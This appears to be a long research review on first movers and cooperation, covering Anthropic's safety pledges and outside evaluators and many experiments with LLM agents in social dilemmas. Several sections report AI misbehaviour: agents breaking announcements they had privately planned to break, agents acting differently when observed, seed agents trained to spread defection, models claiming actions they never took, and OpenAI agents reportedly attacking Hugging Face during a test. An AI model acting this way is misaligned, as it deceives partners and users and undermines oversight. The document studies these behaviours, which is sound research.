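The withdrawal doesn't show what type of first mover Anthropic is. An opportunist would drop a pledge once it became too burdensome, but a cooperative company might do the same if it found that its rivals were not following. The withdrawal does show that the policy bound Anthropic only for as long as the company chose. The arrangement with METR is also voluntary, but six outsiders with a right to publish would make it harder to abandon quietly, which constrains the company a little.

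### Readings of Anthropic's motive

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his first essay, and a reputation for safety could attract investors and customers. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto found interpretations ranging from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a sincere but far too weak proposal. He chose to take Amodei at his word. He also quotes China's Global Times, which saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

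In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, a comment on an earlier essay by Amodei, saanyaojha argued that Amodei had called for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, not only after Anthropic took the lead. This counts against the idea that he suddenly changed his position for convenience. It is weaker evidence against a commercial motive, because a reputation for safety can be as useful to a company that is catching up.

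The terms of access are better evidence than the essay, because a company with something to hide has more to lose by letting outsiders investigate and publish, though how much more depends on what they can find. Reuters notes that experts question the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and that a large bank has whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the same arrangement the best news he had seen all week. If Krell is right, even a company with serious problems could admit the evaluators at little risk, so admitting them would be weaker evidence of what kind of company it is.

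### Whether the first move caused the second

Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become much more interested in the practice. If so, rivals copy Anthropic to compete for staff, and its motive doesn't matter to them. But the evidence is his own recollection. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care.

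Altman's pledge in September followed Amodei's essay and repeated the first step of his plan, which is consistent with influence. But OpenAI had its own reasons to act. In July its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Amodei cited the incident as one of his two main reasons for writing. Altman said that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he was right, the essay may have affected only the timing or form of a decision OpenAI was already considering.

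Both companies were also under the same outside pressure. Alberto writes that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had brought worries about AI safety to a wide audience. The companies also faced the prospect of regulation, although President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Decoder reported in June that Amodei wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties, and that Anthropic had supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. If a company expects the law to require outside scrutiny, it loses little by volunteering for it early.

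The Florida experiment randomly assigned some households to read about a large seed donation. Every AI company saw Amodei's essay, so there is no similar company to show what OpenAI would have done without it. The later agreement between six companies and the White House endorsed similar evaluations, but it cannot isolate the essay's influence because the government was by then involved as well. Records of OpenAI's plans from before 12 September, the day the essay appeared, would be more informative.

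## Experiments with AI agents that see earlier actions

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions based on text describing the situation and its history. Experimenters supply that text, so they can decide which earlier actions the agent sees. In sequential play, one agent acts and another sees that action before choosing. In repeated play, agents choose at the same time but see what others did in earlier rounds. Some experimenters also add an agent that always cooperates and observe how the others respond.

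Most of the evidence comes from repeated play. An agent that gives generously in the first round is a first mover for everyone choosing in the second. But the other agents have also acted by then, so its influence is harder to isolate than in the two-player contribution game.

### Cooperators planted in a group

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents play a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent started with 10 tokens and chose what share of its current wealth to contribute. Every contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to each group member, and agents carried their earnings into the next round. Each group included zero, one or two programmed agents that always contributed everything. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The experiment included 108 sessions and 972 LLM agents in total.

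Without planted cooperators, contributions typically started at about 55% of wealth. In the baseline condition, they fell by 3.1 percentage points a round. One planted cooperator cut the decline to 0.2 points a round, and with two, contributions rose by 1.2 points a round. Showing agents each member's contribution, instead of only the group average, slowed the decline about as much as one planted cooperator did.

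Agents also predicted what the others would give. With two planted cooperators, they underestimated the others' giving by an extra 5 points and gave 4 points less relative to their own predictions. Hu and colleagues interpret the 4 points as free riding on the planted cooperators. But an agent that gives the same as its LLM peers will give less than its partners' average when two of those partners give everything. If all eight LLM agents gave 59%, for example, the average among each one's nine partners would be 68%. This 9-point gap is as large as the two estimates combined, so the estimates are weak evidence that agents became less willing to cooperate.

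After the tenth round, the researchers told each agent that it would play once more, with "9 new strangers". The agent kept a summary of its beliefs but saw no record of contributions. In this extra round, agents that had played with planted cooperators generally gave no more than the others. The exception was GPT-4.1 agents that had seen individual contributions and played with two planted cooperators. These agents gave about 2 tokens more out of 10.

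Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had adapted to their surroundings without adopting a norm. Conditional cooperation would produce the same result, because an agent that has learned that its group is generous has little reason to expect strangers to be generous too. Under either explanation, the planted cooperators' influence mostly disappeared once the agents could no longer see a generous group.

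### Agents trained to persuade

A planted agent may have more influence if it can also argue for cooperation. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once*, using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Teammates make recommendations one after another, then vote on whether the team will cooperate. In an ordinary round, each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6.

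Researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments written by a larger model. They then placed this "seed" agent among four unmodified copies. One seed raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2% of rounds, and a team made up only of seeds cooperated in 95.6%.

Part of the increase may come from the seed's own vote. If members voted independently, replacing one of them with a certain vote for cooperation would raise the rate from 24.8% to about 45% without changing anyone else's choice. The researchers also ran a public goods game without voting, in which contributions by unmodified agents rose by about an eighth with one seed and by a quarter with four. The seeds therefore influenced others, but less than the voting results suggest.

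Hsing and colleagues tested the effect of a stated vote separately from the argument for it by letting seeds state their vote but not give reasons. Teams with one such seed cooperated in 38% of rounds, compared with 62% when the seed could give reasons. Teams that instead had a copy trained on unrelated reasoning problems cooperated in 41%, so stating a cooperative vote seems to have added little.

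The results for larger numbers of silent seeds cast some doubt on this comparison. Three seeds are a majority and can decide the vote, yet teams with three or four silent seeds cooperated in only 50% of rounds. Silencing the seeds may have changed how they voted. If so, the test understates the effect of a consistently cooperative vote.

Cooperation partly survived when the researchers replaced the seeds with unmodified agents. The cooperation rate fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that had reached stable cooperation with one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that previously had three. These agents still saw the previous round's outcome, unlike the agents in the test with strangers. A visible record of success may therefore have sustained cooperation after the first movers left.

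A seed agent can also spread defection. In teams of Llama-3.1-8B agents, one seed trained to argue for defection cut cooperation from 62% to 13%, while a cooperative seed raised it from 62.7% to 97.0%.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found similar damage in a simulation where five agents shared a limited resource. They trained one agent on invented documents that described people as using AI mainly to exploit others. All 15 groups containing such an agent exhausted the resource within 12 simulated months. When the documents described helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted. The harmful agent could mislead others and take too much itself, so its effect was not necessarily due to imitation.

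Hsing and colleagues also placed seeds in a simulated economy where agents met and traded in pairs, so a seed could not reach everyone at once as it can when it speaks to a whole team. Unmodified agents completed trades in 34.8% of their encounters with one another when there were no seeds, 34.5% when seeds made up a fifth of the population, and 38.2% when they made up half. Meeting seeds one at a time thus had little effect on how unmodified agents treated one another, although trade late in the simulation improved considerably when half the agents were seeds.

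### How observed peers affect the next choice

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, removed communication altogether. They had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play six games, in 1,080 runs of 20 rounds each. Every agent saw a summary of the group's last result. They then added links, each letting one agent see what another had done, and varied the number of links from none to all 90 possible.

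Each agent saw some peers and not others, so the researchers could compare its responses to the two groups. In the public goods game, an agent could contribute up to 20 tokens, and each token returned 0.5 to every member. An agent contributed 3.8 tokens more when the peers it could see had given 10 tokens more in the previous round. Its response to peers it could not see was close to zero. Agents also moved towards their visible peers' choices in four other games. They moved away from those choices in the sixth game, where going to a bar was worthwhile only if few others went.

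Agents copied what they saw, but the group did worse when they saw more. In the public goods game, total payoffs fell from 9,299 with no links between agents to 5,514 with all agents linked. The payoff rules imply that average contributions, weighted toward early rounds, fell from about 66% of the endowment to 29%. Without a planted cooperator, agents mostly copied low contributions.

The estimated response also suggests that a first mover has more influence when followers see fewer other agents. A follower that sees only the first mover would give 0.38 tokens more for each extra token the first mover gives. One that sees nine peers would give only about 0.04 more, because the first mover is one-ninth of the average it responds to. The first mover loses 0.5 tokens on each token it contributes and gets back half of whatever the others add. Three followers watching only the first mover would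 return 0.57 tokens to it in the next round, more than it lost, while nine followers who each watched everyone would return 0.19.

### A model that cooperates only in company

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.32 to each member. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. It counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so the cooperation rate can be high even when contributions are small.

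Qwen Plus's behavior changed the most. Its copies never contributed when they played together without messages or a manager, but it always contributed in mixed groups with an elected manager who could reward and punish members.

| Qwen Plus's group | Messages allowed | Manager | Cooperation rate | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copies | No | No | 0% | 0 |
| Own copies | Yes | No | 62% | 5.7 |
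| Own copies | Yes | Yes | 56–76% | – |
| Four other models | Yes | Elected | 100% | 19.0 |
| Four copies of Claude | Yes | No | 99.5%, whole group | 19.5, whole group |

The difference between 0% and 100% therefore combines the effects of messages, peers and a manager. With messages alone, most copies of Qwen Plus contributed something, but not much. Cooperative peers had a larger effect on the amount, and four copies of Claude were enough to keep Qwen Plus near full contribution without a manager.

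Less uniform groups did depend on the manager. Without a manager, mixed groups that included Qwen Plus cooperated 80.5% to 90% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the mixed group without it. When Qwen Plus and Grok were in the same group, both models' cooperation rates gradually fell towards zero by the last round. Groups appear to tolerate at most one unreliable member in five, but this is tentative because each group played only two trials.

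Cooperation rates also differed widely between experiments when the rules had not changed. Two of the experiments included groups of identical models without messages or a manager. DeepSeek's cooperation rate was 64% in one and 97% in the other, while Gemini's was 96% and 55.5%. Qwen Plus stayed at 0% in both, so its response to being grouped with different models is more credible than smaller changes in the other models.

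### When generous partners reduce giving

A first mover's generosity can also make a follower's contribution unnecessary. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which six players each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. The group had to contribute at least 120 units in total, or 20 each if shared equally. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability. All players saw every earlier contribution.

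The group does best by contributing nothing when the probability of loss is below 50% and by reaching the target when it is above 50%. Yet four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed at zero risk, when doing so could only cost them money. In an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, half of the groups met the target at a 90% risk, and none did at 10%.

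The models did respond to partners. The table shows how much each gave over the whole game, with the researchers' standard instructions.

| Model | With five partners that always gave 0 | With five copies of itself | With five partners that always gave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 19.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.4 | 20.4 |
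| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT gave the most when their contributions could make a difference. If their partners gave nothing, the group could not reach the target. If their partners always gave 4, those partners contributed 200 units by themselves. Giving less in the second case resembles the substitution in Varian's model, where a large first gift leaves less for later donors to do. The agents still did not respond optimally, since giving nothing would have earned them the most in both cases.

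Qwen3-235B gave more to partners that gave nothing, including about 12 units after the target was out of reach. In games with partners that always gave the same amount, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. An agent that maximised its own payoff would have varied its contributions much more with risk. These models' failure to adapt was therefore mainly a failure to respond to risk, not to other agents.

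Followers cannot respond to what an agent does in the last round, even if they can see every earlier action. Qwen3-235B usually gave its share for nine rounds and then stopped. Groups of six Gemini copies always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen3-235B copy reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B stopped about as often when its contribution was needed as when it was not, so the withdrawal looks like a habit tied to the round number. The other agents could not have predicted it from the first nine rounds.

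### Game, prompt or model

The form of the game explains why a partner's generosity sometimes leads agents to give more and sometimes less. In an ordinary public goods game, a contribution is worth the same no matter how much others give, and agents that imitate a generous partner give more. In a game where the group must reach a target, agents may give less because generous partners can make further contributions pointless once the target is within reach.

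Some experiments disagreed even when they used the same type of game. Hu and colleagues ran ordinary public goods games with ten agents, as did Ilami and Heydari, and both studies compared showing agents a group summary with showing them individual contributions. Seeing individual contributions slowed their decline in Hu and colleagues' experiment but cut them by more than half in Ilami and Heydari's. The different models may explain this, but the instructions and returns also differed, and only Hu and colleagues let agents build up wealth.

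*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) provides a better comparison of models and prompts. It covers 9,115 runs of five kinds of experiment, using twelve open-weight models. Under identical rules and instructions, average cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model.

Changes in wording or layout could matter just as much. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order cut cooperation by 58 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and by 40 for Llama-3.1. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering cut cooperation by 99 points. Presenting an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to a public good by 21 points. Ilami and Heydari used the same model, and showing it every peer's actions changed its contributions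 by about 37 points. The irrelevant change in layout thus had more than half the effect of full visibility, although the games were different.

Human experiments also do not reliably predict how these groups' behavior changes over time. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, four agents each received 20 points a round, and every contributed point returned 0.4 points to each member. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed close to the human average of about half the endowment. People's contributions typically fall to about 15% by the tenth round, but contributions ended higher than they started for seven models, did not change for three and fell for only one.

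Agents in all these settings responded to what others had done, but a result for one model and set of instructions may not hold for another. A developer who wants a visible first move to encourage cooperation would need to test the models and instructions that the followers will use.

### Records and descriptions

An agent's inferences from a record also depend on whom it believes it is dealing with. Kumar and colleagues had copies of Qwen3-32B play the sender in a trust game. Each copy had $10, and whatever it sent to its partner tripled. Before choosing how much to send, it saw ten of the partner's earlier exchanges, which were either generous or exploitative.

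The researchers had trained the senders on documents about why people use AI assistants. One set described users who mostly wanted to help others, and the other described users who mostly wanted to exploit them.

| Partner and record | Amount sent after training on helpful users | Amount sent after training on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
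| Random device, generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

When a random device set the returns, another player still received the tripled money but didn't choose how much to send back. An exploitative record predicted low returns whether a person or a device had produced it. After training on exploitative users, senders refused to trust a person with such a record but sent most of their money when a device had produced it. They seem to have taken the record as evidence of bad intentions only when a person had chosen the returns.

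How a partner is described can matter even when the partner's record is good. The same senders gave about half as much to a user of an AI assistant as to a person with an identical generous record. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, the documents had changed the follower's initial estimate of a partner's type, and the difference remained after ten good acts.

Some responses do not fit Bayesian updating. After three exploitative exchanges, senders trained on helpful users and senders trained on exploitative users both gave nothing. After ten, when the evidence against the partner was stronger, the senders trained on helpful users gave $4.3. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, training on exploitative users also led senders to give more to a device than to a person with the same bad record. But they gave the device less than senders trained on helpful users did, so the size and pattern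 of these effects depend on the model.

An agent might cooperate more with partners similar to itself because it expects them to make the same choice. Seyedin and colleagues told some agents that the other players were "AI systems like you" and told others that they were human, of unknown type, or a mixture. Five of the six models cooperated 96% to 100% of the time in every condition, so similarity could hardly have increased their cooperation.

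Qwen Plus cooperated 88.5% of the time when it did not know whether the others were human and 96.5% when it thought they were. In another experiment, which included a manager, its rate was only 56% to 76%, so the 8-point difference may be due to chance. Revealing the models' names in mixed groups had no effect, but those groups already cooperated almost all the time. A better test would use a game in which followers are undecided.

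### Rewards instead of inferred goodwill

A designer who controls the rewards can get later agents to contribute even if they don't trust the first mover. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) proposes a sequential public goods game for teams of LLM agents working on a shared task. Each agent sees what its predecessors produced before adding its own work. The designer sets the rewards so that making an effort is each agent's best choice at its turn, given how later agents will respond. Every agent making an effort is then the only equilibrium that survives backward induction.

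The two-player contribution game shows how such a reward can work. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from the paper's own formula. At m = 0.75, a selfish follower earns 1.5 by matching the first mover's contribution and 1.75 by keeping its unit. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for contributing after the first mover has done so, the follower earns 1.8 by matching, so it contributes. If the first mover keeps its unit, the follower can't earn the bonus and keeps its unit too.

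The first mover can therefore expect 1.5 from contributing and 1 from keeping, so it contributes without a bonus of its own. If both players chose at the same time, the designer would have to offer each more than 0.25 to make contributing the better choice whatever the other did. The visible first move saves the designer one of the two bonuses. The follower needs to know the reward and the first mover's act, but not the motive behind it.

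The scheme works only if agents respond to the rewards, which many LLM agents don't do reliably. Bin Tareaf tested this with an ultimatum game, one of the few truly sequential games in this research. A proposer offers the responder part of 100 points, and the responder accepts or rejects. In one version, rejecting earned the responder 40 points, so it should have rejected every offer below 40 and accepted every offer above 40.

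Only one of the twelve models set the right limit for accepting offers, and it was also the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted offers of 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to how people behave in the ordinary version of the game. A designer may have to train agents like these on the rewards as well as describe the rewards to them.

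None of the LLM experiments discussed here varies both whether agents can see the first move and whether they know the return, as Potters and colleagues did with people. The closest is one of the six games in Ilami and Heydari, where agents could take a safe reward of 10 or pay 8 to try an option worth 24, a value they did not know. Total payoffs were 11% higher when agents could see all of one another's choices. But everyone also learned the best reward anyone had found, so agents did not have to infer the option's value from others' choices. The game also had no version in which agents knew the value from the start.

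It is therefore unclear why LLM agents copy contributions. They may infer that contributing benefits them, expect others to contribute, or be returning a favour. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agents may instead be continuing a pattern in the text they have just read, in which case the first mover's apparent motive may not matter.

### Why conduct is weak evidence of an AI agent's motive

An agent's instructions can determine its aims, and other agents usually cannot see those instructions. Huynh and colleagues gave some agents neutral instructions and told others that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units agents gave over the whole game.

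| Model | No stated goal, no risk | Selfish goal, no risk | No stated goal, 10% or 90% risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 39.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

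When there was a risk of loss, copies of Claude or Gemini with selfish instructions gave about the same amount as copies without them. This matches a pooling equilibrium, though the agents may not have been trying to hide anything.

When there was no risk, contributing brought the agent nothing, and the selfish copies of Claude and Gemini almost stopped giving. An agent's choices therefore reveal more about its motives when cooperating does not benefit it, as in the contribution game when too few followers reciprocate. But a follower also has to know how the particular model normally behaves, because at zero risk GPT gave almost nothing and Grok gave nearly everything under either set of instructions.

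An agent told to exploit others can still act cooperatively. In the simulated trading economy, Hsing and colleagues gave the same exploitative instructions to 100 unmodified agents and 100 copies of their trained seed. The seeds completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for the unmodified agents. A partner who inferred the seeds' instructions from their conduct would have been wrong about the instructions but right to expect a successful trade.

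An operator can also replace the model or change its instructions between moves while keeping the same name and record. If there is a 5% chance of this after each round, the chance that nothing has changed after ten rounds is about 60%. Recent acts therefore deserve more weight than old ones, and even a long record may not describe the agent that will act next.

An agent may also behave differently when others can see it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 agents were unusually generous relative to their predictions only when individual contributions were public and the group contained two planted cooperators. The researchers interpret this as a display for an audience and call it a "chameleon" effect. But the same agents also gave about 2 tokens more when they later played with strangers, so an audience they already knew cannot fully explain their generosity. An experiment could distinguish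 a lasting change from a display only if some agents believed that nobody would ever see what they did.

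## Experiments with AI agents' promises, signals and binding commitments

An AI agent can try to influence other agents before they have seen it act, by announcing what it will do, giving something up to send a signal, or binding itself to a course of action. The available experiments with LLM agents mostly test announcements.

### Announcements that agents choose themselves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their actions one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements. After seeing all the announcements, each agent privately chose its action. The agents then learned what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. The next round's planning instructions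 included these ratings.

The private plan shows whether an agent had already decided to depart from its announcement. When an agent broke its announcement, the researchers counted the break as planned if the private plan differed from the announcement. If the two matched, the agent had changed its mind only when it made its final choice.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups where all five ran on the same model.

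| Game | What each agent decides | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the group splits the bill | 97% | 98% | 27% |
| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half go | 49% | 99% | 37% |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74% | 10% | 54% |
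| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to give up a small gain so that nobody suffers a large loss | 29% | 66% | 62% |
| Public goods | How many of five tokens to contribute | 26% | 88% | 20% |
| Weakest link | How much effort to make when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% | 25% | 0% |

No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Overall, the results imply that agents broke about 49% of their announcements and had planned about 79% of these deviations. GPT-5.2 was the clearest exception, having planned only 4.5% of its deviations in the volunteer's dilemma. The plans are text that the models generated, so they may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. The planning instructions also included separate questions about the action and the announcement, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

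Agents that broke their announcements sometimes did so by cooperating. In the diner's dilemma, each agent earns $3 if all five order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one. An agent that orders the expensive dish alone earns $6.80 and leaves the others with $1.80 each. GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2.00. Llama agents announced the expensive dish but almost always ordered the cheap one, and earned $2.99. Yet they gave one another an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5.

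Keeping announcements did not always mean cooperating, either. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma and only 6% in the second, but they still earned about $2 because they were now truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish. In the public goods game, both GPT and Claude agents broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. Judging by the payoffs, GPT agents were by then contributing almost nothing, while Claude agents had gone from nothing to about two tokens out of five. A follower that finds an agent's announcements reliable can therefore predict the agent's choices, but those choices may include free riding.

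### Groups that mix models

Shi and colleagues also put one or two agents in groups where the other agents ran on a different model. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama agent that announced first earned an average of $0.82 a round among four GPT agents, which earned $2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they each earned $2.62. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds. Groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents had almost no gap, because nearly everyone ordered the expensive dish.

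According to the researchers, Llama treats an announcement as a binding commitment, while GPT and Claude treat it as non-binding. So when GPT and Claude say they will order the cheap dish, Llama orders it, but they order the expensive one anyway.

The payoffs allow an estimate of how often this happened. If four agents always order the expensive dish, the fifth loses $3.80 each time it orders the cheap one, and each of the others gains $1.20. The reported averages are consistent with a Llama agent that ordered the cheap dish about 31% of the time among GPT agents and 52% among Claude agents. Among its own copies, it almost always ordered the cheap dish. Llama thus cooperated less in mixed groups, but still often enough to lose money.

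Other results fit the explanation less well. Llama's orders matched the majority's announcements only 52% of the time among GPT agents and 55% among Claude agents, while a coin toss would match about half the time. The evidence is stronger in the public goods game, where Llama's contributions were consistent with 48% of GPT's announcements, but GPT's contributions were consistent with only 7% of Llama's announcements. When two Llama agents played the diner's dilemma with three GPT agents, however, the gap reversed, with the Llama agents earning $4.38 and the GPT agents $1.53. The explanation does not predict this reversal.

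A payoff gap does not always mean exploitation. In the El Farol game, a Claude agent that announced first among four Llama agents earned $7.36 more than they did. The Llama agents nearly always stayed at home, so the Claude agent could go to an empty bar without reducing their payoffs.

### Announcements that researchers assign

When agents write their own announcements, a model can break few promises by promising little. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, prevented this by assigning the announcements. They told a model what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its action. Nine models faced the same combinations of announcements in one-shot versions of the same six games, with three to five players.

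The models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the models did not choose their announcements, these deviations show only how much weight a model gave to a promise that the prompt attributed to it, not whether it made a promise in order to deceive.

Some models seem to have given their assigned announcements no weight. In every group size, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini departed from the announcement in exactly half of the diner's dilemma scenarios and five-sixths (83%) of the public goods scenarios. A model that always ordered the expensive dish would have the first rate, since half of the announcements are for the cheap one, and a model that never contributed to the public good would have the second. Qwen3-30B contributed the announced amount in every public goods scenario, according to its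 most common answer in five attempts.

Some deviations helped everyone. In one scenario, three agents fish in a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. The model has announced that it will take two, and the others have announced four each. If all three keep their word, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing, but the model can prevent this by taking only one fish, as long as the others still take four each. Models deviated 72.9% of the time when doing so could benefit them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it could benefit them only at the group's expense.

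The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations that models gave for 20,428 deviations. About half did not mention the announcement, and only about 16% described the deviation as a broken promise or reasoned strategically about it. The share that did not mention the announcement ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so a model may have taken the announcement into account without saying so.

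### Promises an agent cannot keep

An agent may also break a promise because it has no means of keeping it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that promises to remind a user tomorrow although it runs only when the user writes. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or settings can carry it out. The agent may lack the right tool, it may not be running at the promised time, or the promise may depend on a person it cannot direct.

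The researchers gave models 293 requests that invited such promises, for example to send a reminder or to say when a task had finished. Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about when they would run. In 45.9% of their responses, they promised something impossible or claimed to have done it already. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a more capable model, was 4.4%, but it also judged the responses. These rates apply to requests the researchers chose to test the problem, more than half of which came from hand-written templates.

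The promises in this study were made to human users, but a follower in a game would face the same difficulty. It sees only that an agent promised to act and then did not. Suppose 100 agents promise to contribute later. Sixty are cooperative, but 15 of these have no means of contributing. The other 40 are opportunists that never intended to contribute. The follower sees 55 broken promises and cannot distinguish the 15 made by cooperative agents from the 40 made by opportunists.

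The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A penalty can deter an opportunist, but it will not stop an agent from promising something it wrongly believes it can do. Telling the open-weight models what they could do after the conversation ended cut their failures by nearly half where the promised acts were impossible. It did not help when a scheduling tool was available, because a model can promise a reminder and still not schedule it. A follower that can inspect the agent's tools can recognise a promise the agent cannot keep before relying on it. A visible scheduled task is better evidence than the promise alone, though the agent may still be able to cancel it.

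### Numbers without an agreed meaning

Agents can also send signals that have no agreed meaning. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) studied such signals in 26,880 games, each between two copies of the same model. The models were GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and they played four types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew the other's instructions.

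In one condition, each agent had to send ten numbers to the other before they acted. The second agent saw the first one's numbers before choosing its own. Other pairs wrote in English, produced numbers without any instruction to communicate, saw random numbers from a computer program, or exchanged nothing.

Agents' actions depended on the numbers other agents had written. In one-shot games, random numbers presented in the same way had no such effect, so the agents were not just reacting to the presence of numbers. The numbers agents wrote often repeated values from the payoff table. They may have conveyed something about the sender's plans, or just drawn the receiver's attention to particular payoffs.

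The effect on cooperation differed between models. Structured messages, in numbers or in English, tended to reduce cooperation in pairs that included a selfish agent, but not consistently. A first mover therefore could not count on such a message to increase cooperation, even if followers responded to it.

These numbers cost nothing to send, so the experiment does not test costly signalling.

### A simulation of costly signals

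Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, did give signals a cost, but their agents are simple inherited rules, not language models. Each agent has a probability of sending each of 100 signals and a list stating whether to cooperate or defect when its partner sends each one. The simulation repeats four steps:

1. It pairs 1,800 agents at random, and each sends a signal to its partner.
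2. Each agent looks up its partner's signal in its list and acts accordingly.
3. Each agent receives its payoff from the game, minus the cost of its own signal.
4. A new generation replaces the old one. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit their rules with occasional random changes.

At the start, the program sets a fixed amount between 0 and 0.5 for each signal, which it deducts from the payoff of any agent that sends it. The amount is the same for every sender. For comparison, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma gives each agent a payoff of 3.

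In that game, a partner's cooperation is worth 4 to an agent that defects and 3 to one that cooperates. The most expensive signal therefore breaks even if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by 12.5 percentage points for a defector or 16.7 points for a cooperator. Defectors have more reason to send it, as opportunists did in the signalling game with equal costs. In the stag hunt, where an agent does best by cooperating if its partner does too, the break-even increases are 25 points for a defector and 10 for a cooperator.

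Cooperation in the simulation followed the same pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but defection was more common, and in most encounters one agent cooperated while the other defected. The same happened in the snowdrift game, where an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In the stag hunt, nearly all agents came to cooperate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, when enough agents cooperated on seeing a signal, sending it became profitable and it spread. Defectors then sent it too, agents stopped cooperating in response, and another signal took its place. How common a signal became depended more on its net benefit, including the cooperation it attracted, than on its cost alone. Placing agents on a grid where they met only their neighbours increased cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, because local groups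 could keep their own conventions for longer.

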